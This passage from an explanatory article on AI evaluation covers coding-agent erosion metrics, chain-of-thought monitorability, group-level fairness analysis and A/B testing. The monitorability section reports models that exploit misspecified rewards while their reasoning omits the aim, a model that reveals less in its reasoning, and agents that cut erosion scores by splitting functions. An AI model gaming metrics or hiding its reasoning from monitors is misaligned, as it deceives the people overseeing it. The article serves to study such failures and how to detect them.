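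On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the comparison group's final erosion was 0.43, 0.53 and 0.70 for three of the four models tested. With the reports, it was below 0.01 for all three. The fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had erosion of only 0.05 in the comparison group, mostly because the general instructions had already reduced it.

Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. In the example above, an agent could split function A, which has a complexity of 12, into two functions with complexities of 7 and 6. Erosion would fall from 0.75 to zero, though the program would still have the same 11 branches. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues put helper functions that the program used only once back where they came from, then measured erosion again. For the three models with high erosion, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained.

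The rest of the improvement may also have made the code easier to understand. A short function with a clear name can be easier to follow than the same lines in the middle of a long one, and putting the lines back removes that benefit. The code also became somewhat simpler. The total number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for these three models, and verbosity fell too, although the reports did not cover it. On a second benchmark, in which agents rebuild existing Python libraries, the reports again lowered erosion, but total branching changed by less than 4% for two of the models. A team that uses erosion as feedback should therefore keep other structural measures out of the reports, so that it can tell simpler code from rearranged code.

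Some agents received another kind of feedback, reports listing the lines of code that their own tests had not run. As a side effect, these reports raised erosion on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models.

The effect on correctness is less certain. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received both kinds of report had a pass rate on hidden tests 1.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as zero, the gap grew to 4.0 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

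People can also specify a program's structure themselves. Golatkar and colleagues gave agents a "skeleton" that listed a program's main parts and how they connect, and left the agents to fill them in. Skeletons reduced erosion by 24.7% on average, while instructions that described only the program's behaviour could increase it. Writing a skeleton takes more preparation than an automatic report, but it lets a person decide what good structure is for that program.

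A team might instead use another language model to rate how readable the code is. It could detect misleading names or a confusing design, which the erosion and verbosity metrics don't measure. However, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, warns that the length of an answer can distort such judges' scores. It also suggests that the same bias in reward models may have made AI-written code wordy. A judge with this bias might give high scores to the wordy code that a verbosity metric is meant to catch.

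### What written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A model's monitorability is how well this works.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may be informative. On hard tasks, a model of the usual design has to use the text as working memory, because it has no other way to carry a long series of steps forward. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, so the text is a less dependable guide. Korbak and colleagues also warn that ordinary training can make this reasoning harder to monitor, even when developers never score it.

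Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define the most that any monitor could learn from the text. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, and Y the property that the monitor cares about, such as whether the model's program cheats on its tests. The measure is:

I(Y;Z|X) = uncertainty about Y given X − uncertainty about Y given X and Z

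It is how much a reader learns about Y from the reasoning beyond what they already knew from the prompt. Suppose half of a model's programs for a certain prompt cheat. A reader who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. If the reasoning lets the reader be 90% sure either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. If the reasoning looks the same whether or not the program cheats, it has supplied no information.

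When this quantity is zero, no monitor, however capable, can gain from reading the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also prove that the gain in accuracy can't exceed √(2I), with I measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The limit is useful mainly when I is small. If I is 0.005, reading the reasoning adds at most 10 percentage points. In the example above, the limit is 86 points, while the actual gain is 40, from 50% to 90%.

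A high value does not guarantee successful monitoring, because a real monitor may misread the reasoning or fail to recognise cheating. Accuracy can also be a poor summary when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of programs cheat, a monitor that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time, so even perfectly revealing reasoning can raise accuracy by only one percentage point. The share of cheating programs that the monitor catches is much closer to what a developer wants to know, and it would rise from zero to 100%.

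Developers cannot calculate I(Y;Z|X) without labels showing which outputs have the property. Anwar and colleagues therefore train models on a related quantity that needs no labels, which is how much information the reasoning gives about the output as a whole. This quantity also counts irrelevant information. For example, reasoning that reveals the names of a program's variables would increase it without helping anyone detect cheating. Training on it still helped to preserve monitorability in their experiments.

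### Badly specified rewards

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens to written reasoning when the reward differs from what developers want. They took three open models and trained two versions of each on three tasks. One version received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a reward that favoured something else:

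| Task | What the instructions called for | What the bad reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people liked equally | A higher score for the answer written by Google's Gemini |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | A program that passes some tests but not all |

The versions trained on the bad reward did what it favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the cases where the output exploited the bad reward. The reasoning was mostly about the task as stated in the prompt and left out what training had rewarded.

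Yan and Hewitt summarise the results with two scores. The simpler one multiplies the share of the badly trained model's outputs that the monitor flags by the share of the properly trained model's outputs that it does not flag. The average was 0.17 out of 1, lower than the 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) expected from flagging outputs by coin toss. But a monitor can score below 0.25 and still provide some information, which a coin toss does not. For example, a monitor that flags 18% of the badly trained model's outputs and 5% of the properly trained model's also scores 0.17 (0.18 × 0.95). Readers should therefore look at the two shares separately.

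A stronger monitor helped only a little. It improved the scores on the writing and coding tasks but not on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini. This is consistent with the information measure, since a stronger monitor can't extract information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

The experiment shows that monitorability was low after training on a bad reward, but not how far it fell, because the models had hardly exploited these rewards before training and there was little for a monitor to catch. The rewards were also unusually perverse because they contradicted the task. In a further test on the writing task, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the reward no longer contradicted anything the model had read. Monitorability remained low on average, though one of the three models became easier to monitor.

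Yan and Hewitt's remedy suggests that the low scores were avoidable. They had a second model compare highly rewarded outputs with poorly rewarded ones and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again with this description in some of its prompts, so that it learned to mention the real aim in its reasoning. The share of cases that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. The model still exploited the reward 79% of the time, so the method helps detect the problem but doesn't remove it. The method also produced more false alarms about properly trained models, especially on the judging task.

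### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

A person may be able to follow every word of a model's reasoning and still learn little about how the model reached its answer. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses a refund and reasons, "The customer returned the shoes after 34 days. The policy allows 30 days, so I should refuse." Four questions about this text have different answers:

| Property | Question | A test the retailer could run |
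|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a person follow the text? | Have someone rate its clarity |
| Coverage | Does it contain every step needed to reach the decision? | See whether a supervisor can reach the same decision from it |
| Faithfulness | Does it reflect what the model computed? | Change a detail that the reasoning ignores, and see whether the decision changes |
| Monitorability | Can a reader use it to tell what the model is doing? | Ask a monitor to predict decisions that staff already know |

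The example would score well on the first two properties. But the assistant may have refused because the customer was rude. Staff could rewrite the message politely and submit it again. If the assistant now allows the refund, and neither piece of reasoning mentions tone, the text has left out something that affected the decision. If it refuses again, staff have learned only that tone did not decide this case.

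*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility and coverage by having a language model rate each from 0 to 4. It leaves out faithfulness because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation, so the text can't be compared with it directly. Tests like the retailer's provide only indirect evidence of faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends using several such tests, because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways and no single test detects them all.

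The rater passed some basic checks. Legibility scores fell sharply when Emmons and colleagues scrambled the language of good reasoning, and coverage scores fell when they removed important steps. They then rated five models that were current in 2025, using only hard problems that the models had solved. Average scores were at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, the method is better suited to detecting when a new model does much worse than to ranking models that all do well.

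Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues point out that reasoning may contain part of the final answer, or justify an answer the model had already chosen. A reader could then predict the answer without learning how the model reached it. For instance, Yan and Hewitt's monitor sometimes caught overlong answers because the reasoning listed many topics to cover. This is enough to block bad outputs, but not to show a developer why the model produces them.

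### Lower monitorability in current models

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitorability had fallen while other safety results improved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model stays within its authorised limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is harder for users to manipulate into misbehaving. But it is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was "significantly lower" for most output lengths.

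The fall also makes one of the improvements harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so reduced visibility is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A team in this position should compare flags based on actions alone.

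Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon model as more difficult to monitor than earlier ones, though it still considers the reasoning legible. A developer who tracked only legibility might therefore have missed the change. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report on five conditions:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
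3. The text reflects what the model computed.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better than one that sees only the model's actions.

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so the first to fail shows where to look for the cause. Davies and Bearman examined public reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that each indicator was covered by at least one company, but no company covered all five. The companies also use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare.

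The fifth condition is easy to misread. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 90% when it can also read the reasoning. If better software later raises the actions-only figure to 88%, the benefit of reading the reasoning shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, although the reasoning is as informative as before. Developers should publish both figures as well as the difference.

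### Surface changes and real readers

Erosion and monitorability metrics both distinguish between outputs that an outcome test would score the same, but a system can improve on either through surface changes. An agent can lower erosion by splitting a function in two, and a model can write clear reasoning that omits what decided its answer. The second problem is more serious because reading the reasoning cannot establish whether it reflects the model's computation. Code is what the computer runs, so a programmer with enough time can work out what even a badly organised program does.

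Code and reasoning therefore need different checks. A team can check code by undoing the surface change and measuring again, as Chapados and colleagues did when they restored the helper functions. To check reasoning, the team has to change the situation and see whether the decision and the stated reasons change together.

Most of the scores in these studies come from software or language models, not human readers. Low erosion does not show whether a programmer can understand the code, what it will cost to maintain, or who will have to repair it. A team could test understanding directly by asking programmers to make the same change to two versions of a program, then recording how long they take and how many mistakes they make. This is slow and expensive, but the team could do it occasionally to check that its automatic metrics still measure what they are meant to.

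The retailer could run a cheaper test on its assistant's refusals. Staff choose 100 refusals, of which 50 follow the returns policy and 50 do not. One group of supervisors sees only the customer's message and the refusal, while another also sees the assistant's explanation. Each group has the policy to hand and judges which refusals are correct. These results are invented:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
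|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals approved, out of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong refusals caught, out of 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right judgements, out of 100 | 60 | 65 |

The supervisors' overall accuracy has improved, but they now catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes because the explanations make wrong refusals sound reasonable. In Anwar and colleagues' theory, the gain cannot be negative because an ideal reader would never do worse with more information. Real supervisors can do worse, so the retailer should track how many wrong refusals they catch, separately from their overall accuracy.

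## Breaking results down by group

An average over people can hide a loss as easily as an average over refusals. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a test set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a disaggregated evaluation would give 100% for A and 0% for B.

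Calculating error rates by group is easy, but someone has to choose which groups to compare and which kind of error to count. Figures for small groups are unreliable. Even a large and certain difference between groups does not show that the model is at fault.

### Choosing the groups, the error and the summary

Evaluators often start with groups that already face disadvantage, because a system that performs badly for them can make that disadvantage worse. They can define groups by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible features, such as skin tone and glasses. Social categories shape people's lives more but are harder to record. Asking people directly is usually better than guessing from their appearance, which can be wrong and insulting. Barocas and colleagues add that some people would rather nobody kept a dataset of their group membership, whatever the evaluation might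 reveal.

Looking at one attribute at a time can hide a problem too. The Gender Shades study tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had a higher error rate for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two existing photo collections, so the study built a new collection from the websites of six national parliaments, three in Africa and three in Europe.

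The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of groups. In *meval*, a paper introducing software for comparing groups of patients, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) trained a model to read chest X-rays. One of its labels is "no finding", and a sick patient who gets this label may go untreated. With the same cut-off score for everyone, the rate of this mistake differed significantly between racial groups. AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random healthy patient a higher "no finding" score than a random sick one, did not differ significantly. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the shared cut-off produced a different balance of errors in each, which a hospital tracking only AUROC would have missed.

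Some metrics change with the make-up of a group even when the model works equally well for everyone. Suppose a test catches 80% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If half the group has the disease, 89% of the people flagged are ill, but if a tenth of the group has it, only 47% are. Expected calibration error has a similar problem because it tends to be higher in smaller samples. Sutariya and Petersen therefore advise against comparing groups on precision-recall curves, which depend on how common the condition is, or on the standard calibration error.

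Finally, the team has to summarise the difference. The retailer's assistant closes 72% of English tickets and 52% of Spanish ones. Here it is beside two invented alternatives:

| Version | English | Spanish | Gap | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 72% | 52% | 20 points | 0.72 | 52% |
| Alternative 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.67 | 60% |
| Alternative 2 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 0.94 | 51% |

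Alternative 1 closes more tickets in both languages than the current assistant but looks less fair by both the gap and the ratio. Alternative 2 closes fewer in both and looks the fairest. The worst-group figure avoids this mistake but doesn't reflect results for the other groups. Alternative 1 would keep its 60% even if its English rate fell from 90% to 61%. As with losses from compression, the retailer should publish the underlying rates as well as any summary.

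### Small groups and false alarms

If a model is correct for 80% of the 25 people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about ±16 percentage points, or 64% to 96%. With 2,500 people, the interval is ±1.6 points. A team that wants an interval of ±5 points needs about 250 people in every group.

Few datasets are large enough to break results down by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Gender, age and race or ethnicity together define 32 groups, and nearly half of them have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides how well the model works for them.

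Checking many groups produces false alarms, just as checking many metrics does. If a model treats 40 groups identically, a team that tests each group at the 5% level should still expect about two significant results by chance. The probability of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent.

Comparing every group with every other makes this worse, because 40 groups form 780 pairs. Sutariya and Petersen's software instead compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This needs only 40 tests, but it leaves out young men and older women, so it cannot separate the effect of age from that of gender.

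Noise makes groups look more unequal than they are. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the team tests 100 people from each. The best and worst groups will differ by about 15 points on average, even though the true difference is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of group differences all exaggerate in this way, because they take no account of sampling error. For one of these summaries, the variance between groups, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple correction:

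True variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

If the groups' measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and a typical sampling error of 4 points, the corrected variance is 25 − 16 = 9, which is a standard deviation of 3 points. If the corrected variance is negative, the team reports zero. According to the workshop slides, an exaggerated disparity can lead developers to make unnecessary changes that worsen the model for everyone. Splitting the same people into smaller groups increases the exaggeration, so a team should not compare uncorrected figures from different groupings.

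### Borrowing information from other groups

A team that cannot collect more data can improve its estimate for a small group by using data on the others. The simplest method, called shrinkage, moves each group's result towards the overall average, and moves small groups further:

Estimate = overall average + w × (group's result − overall average)

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + sampling variance of this group)

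Suppose overall accuracy is 80% and true group accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. A group of 25 people scores 60%, with a sampling error of about 8 points. The weight on the group's own score, w, is then 16 ÷ (16 + 64), or 0.2, and the estimate of its true accuracy is 76%. For a group of 2,500 with the same score, w is 0.96 and the estimate is 60.8%.

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues also takes into account which groups resemble each other:

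1. Calculate the raw result for each group.
2. Describe each group by its age band, race or ethnicity, and gender, by its exact combination of the three, and by other facts that may matter, such as its members' average number of hospital stays in the past year.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the raw results from these descriptions, giving more weight to large groups.
4. Penalise the formula for the total size of its coefficients, so that it uses a description only if this clearly improves the fit.
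5. Choose the strength of the penalty by fitting the formula to nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the rest, ten times over.

The formula reproduces the raw results when there is no penalty and gives every group the same figure when the penalty is very strong. The best setting is usually somewhere in between.

To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Structured regression came much closer to the true figures than the raw results did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true figure about as often as they should. Two older shrinkage methods gave similarly accurate estimates, so most of the benefit comes from shrinkage itself. The regression's main advantages are its confidence intervals and its ability to test explanations.

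The researchers asked whether clinical differences could explain why a model referred some groups for extra care more often than others. Adding age, race and gender still improved the predictions, so the recorded clinical facts did not fully explain the differences in referral. The researchers detected no variation between groups in the share of readmitted patients the model had missed, but the intervals were too wide to conclude that the groups fared equally.

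A second test shows that a large dataset can contain few people. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings that five commercial speech-recognition systems had transcribed. When they treated each recording as independent, race and gender appeared to have a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and the evidence for this combined effect disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first. The separate effects remained. The retailer should count customers as well as tickets, because one person may write ten times about the same refund.

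Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a related method. It treats each group's true error rate as a sum of parts. For young women these would be:

Error rate = shared level + effect of being a woman + effect of being young + effect specific to young women

SureMap works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's raw error rate and count its members.
2. Estimate how much results vary from person to person, assuming that this is the same in every group.
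3. Assume that each kind of effect follows a bell curve around zero, and choose how wide each curve should be. A formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate predicts how far the final figures would be from the truth, so the team can choose the widths without setting any data aside.
4. Find the most probable error rate for each group, given both the raw results and the curves.

SureMap moves a small group's estimate towards those of groups that share its age or sex. It clearly beat the raw results, ordinary shrinkage and structured regression on a set of patient records and on a test in which a language model predicted people's incomes. On speech recognition, it did about as well as ordinary shrinkage.

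The method can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model, which need to share only group averages and counts. In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, sharing roughly halved the typical error of the raw figures, and estimates improved in all but two places. Sharing with just one other organisation also helped.

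All these methods assume that results for some groups help estimate results for others. Khodak and colleagues also assume that errors are roughly bell-shaped, and SureMap lost its advantage on a metric with many extreme values. The assumption that results vary equally within each group holds only approximately for accuracy, because right and wrong answers vary more in a group with 60% accuracy than in one with 80%.

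The most serious drawback of shrinkage is that it makes groups look more alike. If the model really is right about only 60% of people like the 25 in the example, the adjusted figure of 76% hides most of the harm. A team should use such estimates to decide where to collect more data, not to clear a model. Khodak and colleagues give a similar warning and also recommend examining confidence intervals.

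### Why an accurate model can give unequal results

More data would not remove every performance gap between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently for different groups, because the groups themselves differ.

Suppose everyone has either a 20% or a 60% risk of a disease. A model knows each person's risk exactly and flags those at 60%. Half of group A is at high risk, but only a tenth of group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

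| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people, all flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Flagged people who become ill | 300 | 60 |
| Unflagged people who become ill | 100 | 180 |
| Precision (share of flagged people who become ill) | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (share of ill people whom the model flagged) | 75% | 25% |
| False alarms (share of well people whom the model flagged) | 33% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |

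The model performs worse for group B on sensitivity, but worse for group A on false alarms and accuracy. Its precision is the same for both groups. The model already estimates everyone's risk correctly, so better predictions cannot resolve the conflict between these metrics.

The clinic could make sensitivity equal. To catch 75% of the ill people in group B, it would have to flag all 100 high-risk people and 600 of the 900 at low risk. Precision in group B would fall to 26%. The clinic would also treat people with the same 20% risk differently, flagging most of them in group B and none in group A.

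Three standards conflict here. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same spread of scores in every group, which makes sensitivity and false alarm rates equal. Demographic parity requires that the overall spread of scores be the same in every group. The model in the example meets only sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, when the outcome is more common in one group, a model that fits the data well for every group satisfies sufficiency but violates the other two.

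Features, outcomes and risk scores are three factors that might explain a gap between groups. A factor explains the gap if the gap disappears when comparing groups with the same mix of that factor. Which factors can do this depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues work through six possibilities, and the table simplifies their results.

| How the groups differ | Example | What explains the gap if the model does not know the group | What explains it if the best possible model knows the group |
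|---|---|---|---|
| Features differ, but the same features carry the same risk | One group is older | Features | Features or risk scores |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | A disease is more common in one group, with the same symptoms | Outcomes | Risk scores |
| The same features carry different risks, or the outcome looks different | A disease causes different symptoms in each group | Neither features nor outcomes alone | Risk scores |

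In the second row, a model without access to group membership satisfies separation, but the same score means different things in different groups. Giving the model group membership improves its predictions and makes scores mean the same thing in each group, but it also makes sensitivity unequal. A developer who withholds group membership to make the model fairer may therefore do better on one fairness standard and worse on another.

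### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to find out what explains a gap. To examine group B:

1. Choose something that might explain the gap, such as risk.
2. For every person in the whole population, estimate the chance that someone with that level of risk belongs to group B.
3. Give each person a weight equal to that chance. The weighted population now has the same mix of risks as group B.
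4. Subtract the weighted population's result from group B's own result.

In the example, sensitivity is 56% for the two groups combined and 25% for group B, a gap of 31 points. Group B contains one in six of the high-risk people and nine in 14 of the low-risk people. Weighting people by these shares makes the 600 high-risk people count as 100 and the 1,400 low-risk people count as 900. The combined sensitivity then falls to 25%, the same as group B's, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

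Such a result is weak evidence of a model's quality. Suppose another model flags only the people at 20% risk. It catches 25% of ill people in group A and 75% in group B. Weighting by risk removes this gap too, even though the model flags the wrong people. Teams therefore need to check the model's quality separately, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge.

In simulations, the weighted comparisons generally behaved as the theory predicts. The researchers then used Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Recorded features, such as education and occupation, explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups in the income task, but generally not in the insurance task. There, adding race or ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that something linked to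 race or ethnicity, but missing from the other features, affects who has public insurance, though the comparison cannot identify what it is.

### Harmless causes and hidden injustice

A gap between groups can lead a team to blame the wrong cause if other factors also differ between the groups. Barocas and colleagues describe a NIST evaluation of face-recognition systems, which found that the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups, and this may have caused the gap. To separate such causes, an evaluator can keep the other factors constant or test a range of values for each. Keeping them constant can hide problems, though. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, and a test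 with only well-lit photographs would not show this.

Adjusting for a cause can also hide a real injustice. Suppose that 20% of the retailer's English tickets are refund disputes, compared with 70% of its Spanish ones. The old assistant closed 60% of tickets of every kind. The retrained one closes 40% of disputes and 80% of other tickets, in both languages. These rates produce the 72% and 52% in the table of alternatives, so the mix of tickets explains the entire gap.

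Adjusting for the type of ticket could lead the retailer to miss a language problem. Customers who write in Spanish may have more disputes because the retailer mistranslated its Spanish size guide, so they keep receiving clothes that do not fit. The adjustment then removes the effect of the retailer's own mistake. In medicine, likewise, group A may have more high-risk people because of bad housing or poor access to care. The weighted comparison shows that the model did not create the difference in risk, but the difference may still be unfair.

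The adjusted gap is still useful for deciding what the retailer should repair. Retraining the assistant on Spanish text would probably achieve little, while fixing the size guide and the handling of disputes would help. Herlihy and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition. If a group's recordings have worse sound quality, its members still get worse transcripts, but developers know to work on removing noise.

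So a team needs both figures. The unadjusted gap shows who gets worse service, which a side-effect metric should reveal first, and the adjusted gap helps to find the cause. Neither gap shows what would happen if the retailer put the old assistant back. The team would need a randomised test to find that out. Pfohl and colleagues also limit their analysis to cases where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and point out that even an accurate model can increase disparities, depending on how people use it.

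### When the data leave people out

All these comparisons can fail if the records omit some people. Suppose people in group B often cannot afford a doctor, so the hospital records only half of those who become ill but everyone who stays well. Of the 100 high-risk people, 60 become ill. The records include 30 of them and all 40 who stay well, so the apparent risk for high-risk people is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. For low-risk people, the apparent risk is 11%.

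A model that learns from these records will predict 43% and 11% for group B. If the hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it will flag nobody in this group, although 100 people have a true risk of 60%. The predictions match the records perfectly, so checking whether the same score means the same risk in each group will not reveal the problem. Weighting by score would not help either, because it uses the same records.

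The damage depends on why people are missing from the data. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if the chance of being included depends only on a person's group or recorded features, the best model that uses group as an input still works for the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores will be wrong, but a given score will still correspond to the same risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, the same score may correspond to different risks in different groups. A team cannot tell which case applies from the records alone and needs outside information, such as a survey that follows a random sample of people whether or not they see a doctor.

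Evaluators sometimes create this problem themselves, for example by testing a face-identification system only on photographs in which software has already detected a face. The test then leaves out everyone whose face the software failed to detect.

### Improving the worst group

Developers who find a poorly served group often try to raise the lowest group score. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studies one way of doing this, called prompt optimisation. Software rewrites a language model's instructions many times and keeps the version that performs best. Developers usually report the worst-group gain, the lowest group score with the new instructions minus the lowest with the old ones.

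This figure can be positive by luck, because the developers pick the best of many versions. To estimate how much luck contributes, Marchenko and Somov repeatedly resampled the test examples and adjusted each version's results so that its average gain was zero. They then recorded the largest gain in each sample. Each score below is the mean of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases.

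| | Toxic comments, by identity mentioned | Contradictions between sentences, by genre | Toxic comments, by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Versions compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Average best gain from luck alone | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Chance of a gain this large from luck alone | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

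Only the result for contradictions is hard to explain by luck. In the first test, the best version's result was worse than luck alone would produce on average.

The worst-group gain, which is the change in the lowest score, can also miss an improvement in the group that started lowest. In the test with six languages, Amharic started with the lowest score, and one version raised it by 6.1 points, a significant gain. German then had the lowest score, after a drop small enough to be noise, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant. A team should therefore report the change for the group that started lowest as well as the worst-group gain.

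Using more groups can also make a gain harder to detect. When Marchenko and Somov treated the contradiction test as a single group, 17 of 22 optimised versions showed a significant gain. When they split the same examples into ten random groups, none did, even though the average effect was the same size. Each group contained fewer examples, so the lowest group score was noisier.

Four versions of the instructions produced significant gains for the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov tried the same instructions on two other language models, and none of the gains appeared on either. In three of the eight comparisons, the group did significantly worse than with the original instructions. The sample is small and comes from older models on yes-or-no tasks, but the result is a good reason for a company to repeat its group tests whenever it changes models.

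### Groups that nobody listed

A team can protect only the groups it knows about. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, examine what happens to the others. A common training method, group DRO, makes the largest error among the known groups as small as possible. The invented figures below show how this can harm a group that developers left out:

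| | Share of people | Error with model 1 | Error with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known group 1 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Known group 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Omitted group | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 13% | 22% |

Ordinary training selects model 1 because its average error is lower. Group DRO uses only the two known groups, so it selects model 2, whose largest error on those groups is 20%, compared with 30% for model 1. However, model 2 has twice model 1's error on the omitted group.

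Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training is already as good as group DRO for the remaining groups, or some solution that group DRO could produce is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. The proof does not show that every omitted group suffers, or how likely the second outcome is.

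Their own method, MARLA, needs no group labels. It starts with an ordinary model and finds cases where the model gave the right answer a low probability. It then finds the main directions in which the model's internal representations of these cases vary, and corrects the model's output along those directions only. MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. The largest improvement was on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 42% with ordinary training to 75%. Average accuracy there fell from 89% to 80%, so many patients outside the worst group got worse predictions.

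Gourabathina and colleagues also tested what happens when developers know only some of the groups. Using a set of online comments, they chose each method's settings based on one identity group, such as Muslims, then measured accuracy for all the identity groups. Worst-group accuracy was about 48% with ordinary training and 65% to 67% with MARLA. Group DRO reached 63% to 67%, so the harm described in the proof does not always occur. Another method, AFR, reached only about 38%, although its results varied widely between runs. AFR had scored 69% in a separate test where developers knew every group.

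MARLA can find a neglected group only if the data contain enough of its members and the model is unsure or wrong about them. Customers who stopped writing to the retailer because its earlier answers were useless no longer send tickets, so neither MARLA nor staff who read the assistant's mistakes will find them.

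## Randomised tests on live products

The retailer can run an A/B test to find out whether the retrained assistant is making service worse. A random half of its customers get the new assistant, while the other half keep the old one. Holidays, price changes and differences between customers then affect both halves about equally, so a clear difference in complaints or phone calls probably comes from the assistant. A test on stored questions can't measure complaints or phone calls, because no customers receive the answers.

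### Why "no significant worsening" is weak evidence

Suppose the retailer puts 1,000 customers in each group and counts complaints. Fifty people complain in the old assistant's group and 65 in the new one's. A one-sided test at the 5% level gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the team reports "no significant worsening". But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 3.2. The result is compatible with no harm and with complaints rising by more than half.

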